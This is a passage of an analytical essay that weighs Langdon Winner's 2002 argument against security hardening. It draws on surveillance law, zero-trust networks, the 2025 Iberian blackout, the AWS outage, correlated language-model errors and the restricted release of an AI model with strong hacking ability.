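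Winner was further off about the Terrorism Information and Prevention System (TIPS), whose name he got slightly wrong. TIPS was a Justice Department plan to have workers such as truck drivers and meter readers report suspicious activity. He wrote as if it were already changing social life, but it never got that far. The Postal Service declined to take part, politicians in both parties objected, and Congress banned it in the Homeland Security Act, which Bush signed five weeks after the date of the column. Official appeals for vigilance continued under the slogan "If You See Something, Say Something".

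Congress repeatedly renewed sections 206 and 215 of the Act, then let them lapse on March 15, 2020, although agents could keep using them in investigations that had begun earlier. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed them as expired. Sections 213 and 219 were not among the sixteen that the Department of Justice named as due to expire at the end of 2005, and both are still law. Section 213 lets police search a home and tell the owner only afterwards. National security letters, with which the FBI can demand certain records without asking a judge, also remain law. The Act strengthened them too, according to *Government Collection of Private Information* (Liu and Doyle, 2011).

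The main fight in 2026 is over a later law, Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008. It let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a court order for each one, once a court had approved the procedures for up to a year. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners. The section was automatically repealed on June 12, but existing orders remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that they expire on March 17, 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the section before then, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms, such as a warrant requirement.

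A yearly approval for a whole programme looks more like a general warrant than sections 206 or 219 did, though its official targets are foreigners abroad.

### Does suspicion destroy freedom?

Winner writes that for any society that adopts pervasive suspicion, "an inevitable consequence is the destruction of civil freedom". His examples are the Soviet Union under Stalin and North Korea under Kim Il Sung. But those regimes watched people mainly to protect their own rule, and they would have been unfree even if they had left every power station unguarded. Free countries that tightened their security would be a fairer test.

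Fridlund describes two such cases. After IRA bombs did an estimated $3 billion of damage in London's financial district, the authorities put a "ring of steel" around it in 1993 to control traffic. It had so many cameras that the district became one of the most closely watched places in the world. Sweden began requiring shelters in new apartment houses in 1945, and by the 1990s it had more than 66,000, enough for over 6.5 million of its 8 million people. Both countries stayed free, though Londoners lost some privacy. The Swedes gave up hardly any liberty, because a concrete shelter works without anyone watching the people inside.

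Winner's idea of hardening includes both walls and surveillance, but most of his argument applies only to surveillance. His historical examples are also evidence against the word "inevitable". He lists the Palmer raids, the internment of Japanese Americans and the persecutions of the McCarthy era, all of which ended, though too late for many of the victims.

The harm after 2001 was also more uneven than Winner suggests when he says the new measures put "our whole population under suspicion". Most Americans put up with longer queues, while the authorities held 762 foreigners on immigration charges in connection with the investigation of the attacks, according to a later count by the Justice Department's inspector general. Winner does mention the detention of hundreds of Muslims and Arabs, which is much stronger evidence for his case than the cement barriers in Washington.

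But the barriers do affect people. Fridlund compares them with what ordinary people used in earlier attacks. When the British bombarded Copenhagen in 1807, residents read in the main newspaper that they should keep water on every floor, wait for a bomb to burst and then rush in with a bucket. One merchant wrote that his wife had put out seven bombs, some with the firemen's help and the rest with her servants.

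Bollards, the waist-high posts that keep car bombs away from buildings, give passers-by nothing to do except notice them, whereas a bucket gave frightened people something useful to do. When a Brooklyn rail terminal opened behind 14 large bollards in 2009, some people thought they were needed, some thought they were useless and others disliked the reminder of terrorism. Fridlund concludes that things meant to relieve anxiety also heighten it, which supports Winner's complaint. But Washington's barriers were older than Winner implies, since the White House got its first in 1983. Such barriers also aren't always permanent. In 2006 New York City ordered about 30 buildings to remove theirs.

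### Zero trust

Computer security now withdraws trust more completely than anything Winner described in 2002. Organisations used to protect their networks with a strong outer barrier and give anyone inside it a good deal of freedom. In 2004 a group of large companies formed the Jericho Forum to argue that the barrier no longer worked. With the consulting firm Forrester Research, they developed an alternative called zero trust, whose slogan is "never trust, always verify". Every person and device must prove they have permission, software records what each of them does, and suspicious behaviour can get a user locked out. Hoof dates its adoption as the standard for the US federal government to 2021 at the latest.

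Suspicion probably doesn't always destroy freedom, since there is little sign that login checks have made federal offices miserable places to work. People rarely take the checks as an accusation, and the checks stop a thief with one stolen password from getting into the whole network.

Hoof worries instead about who controls the checks. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), his new cost-cutting body, "full and prompt access" to their unclassified records and computer systems. According to Hoof, DOGE used administrator privileges on a central identity portal to change other people's permissions and cut agencies off from their own systems. It also halted wage payments and froze project budgets. Old databases in COBOL, a programming language from the late 1950s, were the most resistant, as DOGE's AI tools handled COBOL badly.

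The president's order probably mattered more than the software, since he could have had older, separate systems opened one at a time. But that would have taken longer and required more people to cooperate, any of whom might have refused. A zero-trust network therefore still depends on trust. It shifts trust from thousands of ordinary users to a few administrators, who receive much more of it, as pilots did when airlines fitted the doors.

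## Winner's safer designs, later infrastructure failures and AI

In one paragraph near the end of his column, Winner makes four proposals as an alternative to guards and surveillance. Engineers should build systems that are loosely coupled and forgiving, so that people can bear a disruption and repair it quickly. Communities should draw on local, renewable energy and materials instead of global supplies. Neighbours should know the people who run the equipment "in a variety of roles and settings", not only as technicians. Society should start to rely less on the "overwhelming, risk-laden powers" it takes from nature. Winner names no existing system of this kind and gives no costs.

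An accident in New York gives some support to the proposal about operators, which sounds the most sentimental of Winner's proposals. Perrow (2008), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, describes how the city's air traffic control centre lost its telephone links to pilots in September 1991. AT&T had tried to switch to its own generators during a heat wave, but a badly set relay blocked their power and batteries took over. The batteries lasted six hours, and nobody noticed until they were nearly flat. The three employees who should have been watching the power levels were away all day at a class on a new alarm system. Airlines cancelled more than 400 flights. The union said layoffs had left far fewer people qualified to do the work. The accident is good evidence for keeping enough people who know the equipment, though it probably made no difference whether their neighbours knew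 them.

### Smaller targets

Five years after Winner's column, Perrow developed an idea much like its last proposal in far more detail. His 2007 book *The Next Catastrophe* urged the United States to "shrink the targets". According to a review in American Scientist, he wanted to break up concentrations of dangerous energy (such as dams and explosive or toxic substances), of people who live close to it, and of economic and political power, while Winner's proposal covers only dangerous energy.

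For example, railways carried chlorine through American cities in 90-ton tank cars, and Perrow wanted smaller loads and routes that avoided the cities. In a 2007 *Book Review*, the security scholar Paul Stockton contrasts this with the government's freight rail plan, which called for secure storage yards, faster trips and fewer unattended cars. Those measures would make the chlorine harder to reach, but Perrow's would expose fewer people to a release, whether a bomb, a tornado or a derailment caused it, without placing anyone under suspicion.

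The size of the danger is uncertain. Perrow's book says that a release could endanger up to seven million people, while a short article in Communications of the ACM with a similar argument cites official estimates of one million. The article concedes that nuclear plants can't be made smaller, and proposes breaking up the companies that own them instead. It suggests that New Orleans could be a third of its size, on higher ground, and still be one of the country's biggest ports. That may be true, but most of the residents would have to live elsewhere.

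Perrow and Winner both know what they want to build, while Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, is more interested in how governments decide. Governments rely on risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which work best on dangers that experts have already defined. Toxicologists, for example, have tended to study chemicals one at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. Jasanoff would keep these methods but also have the public help answer some plain questions: what is the purpose, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how can anyone know? If Congress had asked who would be hurt by its security measures in 2001, immigrants would have been an obvious answer. But she admits that openness can inflame a dispute instead of settling it, and an engineer couldn't use her questions to work out how tightly to couple a grid.

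Good advice may also fail because somebody profits from ignoring it. Brian Martin, an Australian social scientist writing in the 1990s, thought that most people who cause a hazard gain nothing from the hazard itself. The companies that made ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, would have been better off with a tougher ozone layer. But he argued that a few powerful groups do benefit from vulnerability, including central energy suppliers, whose customers must keep buying because they cannot produce their own energy. Part of his evidence is that an American commission recommended more solar energy in the early 1950s, but the big investments went to nuclear power.

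Planners may have made that decision simply because they expected reactors to be cheaper, so it doesn't show their motive. Martin himself calls this part of his argument contentious. Perrow's explanation, which requires fewer assumptions, is that companies dislike expensive rules and help pay for the campaigns of the politicians who write them. But Stockton reports that both houses of Congress voted in 2007 to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government, over the industry's objections.

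### Ten towns and their generators

There is also an innocent reason to build large networks, which is that they save equipment. Suppose that ten towns each need one generator, and that any generator is out of order 5% of the time, independently of the others. If every town buys its own spare, a town goes dark only when both of its machines fail:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

This takes twenty generators. Now suppose that the towns link up and share three spares, which makes thirteen. The network runs short only when four or more are out at once. Subtracting the chances that none, one, two or three are out gives:

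1 − (0.51334 + 0.35123 + 0.11092 + 0.02140) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31%

The towns have saved seven generators, and the network is short of power only slightly more often than a single town with its own spare would be dark. Most shortages leave nine working generators for ten towns, so operators can cut off one town and keep the rest supplied. If the towns take turns being cut off, each is dark about 0.034% of the time, or three hours a year, compared with 22 hours for a town with its own spare.

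Linking also makes all ten towns depend on the same wires and control room, so one fault can black them all out at once. With private spares, the chance of coincidental breakdowns doing this is practically zero. However, such shared faults would have to black out all ten towns for about 19 hours a year to cancel the advantage of linking.

Real grids do much better than that. After Europe's worst blackout in more than twenty years, in April 2025, Spain took about 16 hours to restore power. Measured by total hours without power, linking grids is clearly better than keeping them separate. Winner's case for looser systems must therefore depend either on the extra harm when everyone loses power at once and no neighbour has a generator to lend, or on attackers, who can make backups fail together.

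### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The April 2025 blackout was not caused by an attack. A panel of 49 experts found many interacting causes, most of them related to voltage, in its final report for the European association of grid operators, published in March 2026 (ENTSO-E 2026).

Grid operators keep voltage down partly by having power stations and large coils called shunt reactors absorb reactive power, energy that moves back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. When a generator that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises. Other generators may then disconnect to protect themselves, which raises the voltage further.

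In the half hour before the blackout, power flows twice began to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings but raised the voltage in doing so. According to ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), low voltage during the swings had led operators to disconnect some shunt reactors, which staff had to reconnect by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation dropped out around Granada. Another 727 megawatts followed in Badajoz nineteen seconds later, and 928 more across five provinces a second after that.

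Automatic systems began cutting off customers, the usual remedy for a power shortage, but this could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the first loss, the grid had failed across mainland Spain and Portugal.

Looser coupling, in the sense of more slack, would have helped. Spain sometimes allowed its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts, which left little room before generators disconnected. The limit in Portugal was 420. Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as the rules required and faced no penalty. Many generators also had protective settings that departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

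It is less clear that Spain would have been better off with fewer links to its neighbours. The blackout suggests that the most useful links disconnect quickly and can be reconnected quickly. The lines to France disconnected automatically during the collapse, and the rest of Europe kept its power, apart from a small area near the border. According to a preliminary chronology from ENTSO-E (2025), operators had one French line live again by 12:44 and the Moroccan connection by 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power began to revive the grid. Portugal's two such plants failed at first and started only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain then sped up the restoration. Operators finished restoring Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

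The blackout fits less well with Winner's faith in local, renewable supplies. Solar and wind made up about 70% of generation in mainland Spain just before it, according to Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank. The outage raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewables, though the government and some experts rejected them (Euronews, 2026). PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reports that ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, blamed voltage control, not renewables.

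That oversimplifies a little, because many wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that took no account of voltage. The panel's remedies use existing technology, so this is a fault in how Spain connected renewables, not a reason to avoid them. But small solar installations, including some on houses, also disconnected and made matters worse. A town full of solar panels still depends on the grid unless it also has equipment, such as batteries and suitable controls, to disconnect and run alone.

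### The Amazon outage

Six months later, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, began with the parts meant to prevent one. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* concerns a database service in northern Virginia, whose address other programs look up in a directory. Three identical programs kept the directory up to date, each in a separate location so that the others could carry on if one failed.

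Late on October 19, 2025, one of the three programs was running unusually slowly. It had checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but before it acted, a second program installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow program then overwrote the new list with its old one, which the second program deleted, and this left the directory entry empty. The automation could not repair the entry, so people had to. Perrow had observed years earlier that safety devices cause many accidents because they add complexity.

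Engineers restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the trouble had spread to the system that starts new virtual servers, which relied on the database to track the physical machines underneath. When the database came back, so many machines needed attention at once that requests expired before the system could finish them, and it kept adding more to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Next, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because its network connections weren't ready, until someone switched off the automatic removal. Most services had recovered by 2:20 the following afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours after the start, though a few database clusters took until the next morning.

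Looser coupling helped in this outage where it existed. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use them, although the copies became out of date. But some of the apparent separation wasn't real. For a while, certain customers of Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, couldn't run queries anywhere in the world because the software relied on a system in Virginia to identify them. The support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because another system gave it bad account information.

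Amazon's repairs add slack, for example by limiting how much capacity a failed health check can remove. A company with a server on its own premises would have avoided the outage, but it would have to fix its own breakdowns the rest of the time.

### AI as something to depend on

Neither the 2002 column nor its 2003 reprint mentions AI, but Winner's argument about dependence is easy to extend to it, since AI services need large amounts of infrastructure and other organisations increasingly rely on those services. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Perplexity users were among those who lost access that night, so anyone who kept one as a backup for the other could use neither. The same article quotes Harshit Omar of the technology company FluidCloud, who thinks AI adoption is making infrastructure more complex and fragile. He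 may be right in general, but this outage is poor evidence for his view, since Amazon describes an ordinary timing fault and does not mention AI as a cause.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats shared dependence as a separate risk. If banks, hospitals and other critical services all rely on a few general-purpose AI systems, a flaw in one system could disrupt many of those services at once. Perrow had made the same complaint about Microsoft Windows, and the article in *Communications of the ACM* recommended using more varied operating systems.

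Variety may be harder to get with AI. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of many language models. On one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A hospital that uses one model to check another therefore gets less protection than it appears to, much like a town whose spare generator runs on the same fuel line as its main one.

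A second supplier would still help if the first went offline, provided the two don't share a data centre. For the mistakes, a better backup may be a person who can still do the job. This is close to what Winner wanted from local operators. It is also expensive, because an organisation that bought AI to save on staff would have to keep some of them and give them enough practice to do the job.

### Flaws, patches and the November 2026 outages

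AI also affects infrastructure systems that don't use it, because it can find weaknesses in their software. Historically, attackers have not been the main problem. Perrow cites a Canadian study of 347 software-related and other computer failures in critical infrastructure between 1994 and 2005. Most were unintentional, and none set off explosive or toxic materials. But the study covers a period when finding and exploiting a flaw took scarce human skill.

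Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

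There was an indirect link, however, because organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and a hurried patch can break the system it is supposed to protect. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the outage at the National Security Agency. This official explanation covers only that outage and does not explain what grounded the planes.

Software patches caused failures long before AI was used to find flaws. Perrow describes how Skype, the internet telephone service, failed for two days in August 2007 after many customers downloaded Windows updates at the same time. The overload exposed a fault that had been dormant in Skype's software for four years. A loosely coupled way to patch is to update a few machines, wait, and then update the rest. But waiting gives attackers more time to use the flaw, and AI that can turn a known flaw into a working attack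 makes the wait more dangerous.

### Who may use Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release, citing a large increase in its ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. The restricted release is a good test of Winner's worry about closed knowledge, which began with government web pages about water systems and power plants.

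The main argument for the restriction is that it gives defenders a head start. They have to find a flaw, write a patch and get it onto every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that somebody missed. Winner's objection to secrecy is also weaker here than it was for the web pages, because a description of how a water system works is useful to citizens and scholars, but few citizens need a working method for breaking into one.

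However, a private company chose who could be trusted, and the people who depend on the software had no say. A town that runs its own waterworks, the sort of operator Winner hoped for, could use the model only if the company selected it. Otherwise it had to hope that one of those selected would fix the software it used. Outsiders also had trouble judging whether the danger justified the secrecy. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

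The restriction is easier to defend because Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use soon afterwards, on June 9. The town could now ask it about the waterworks, but safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the town might not get its full help with the security questions that mattered most.
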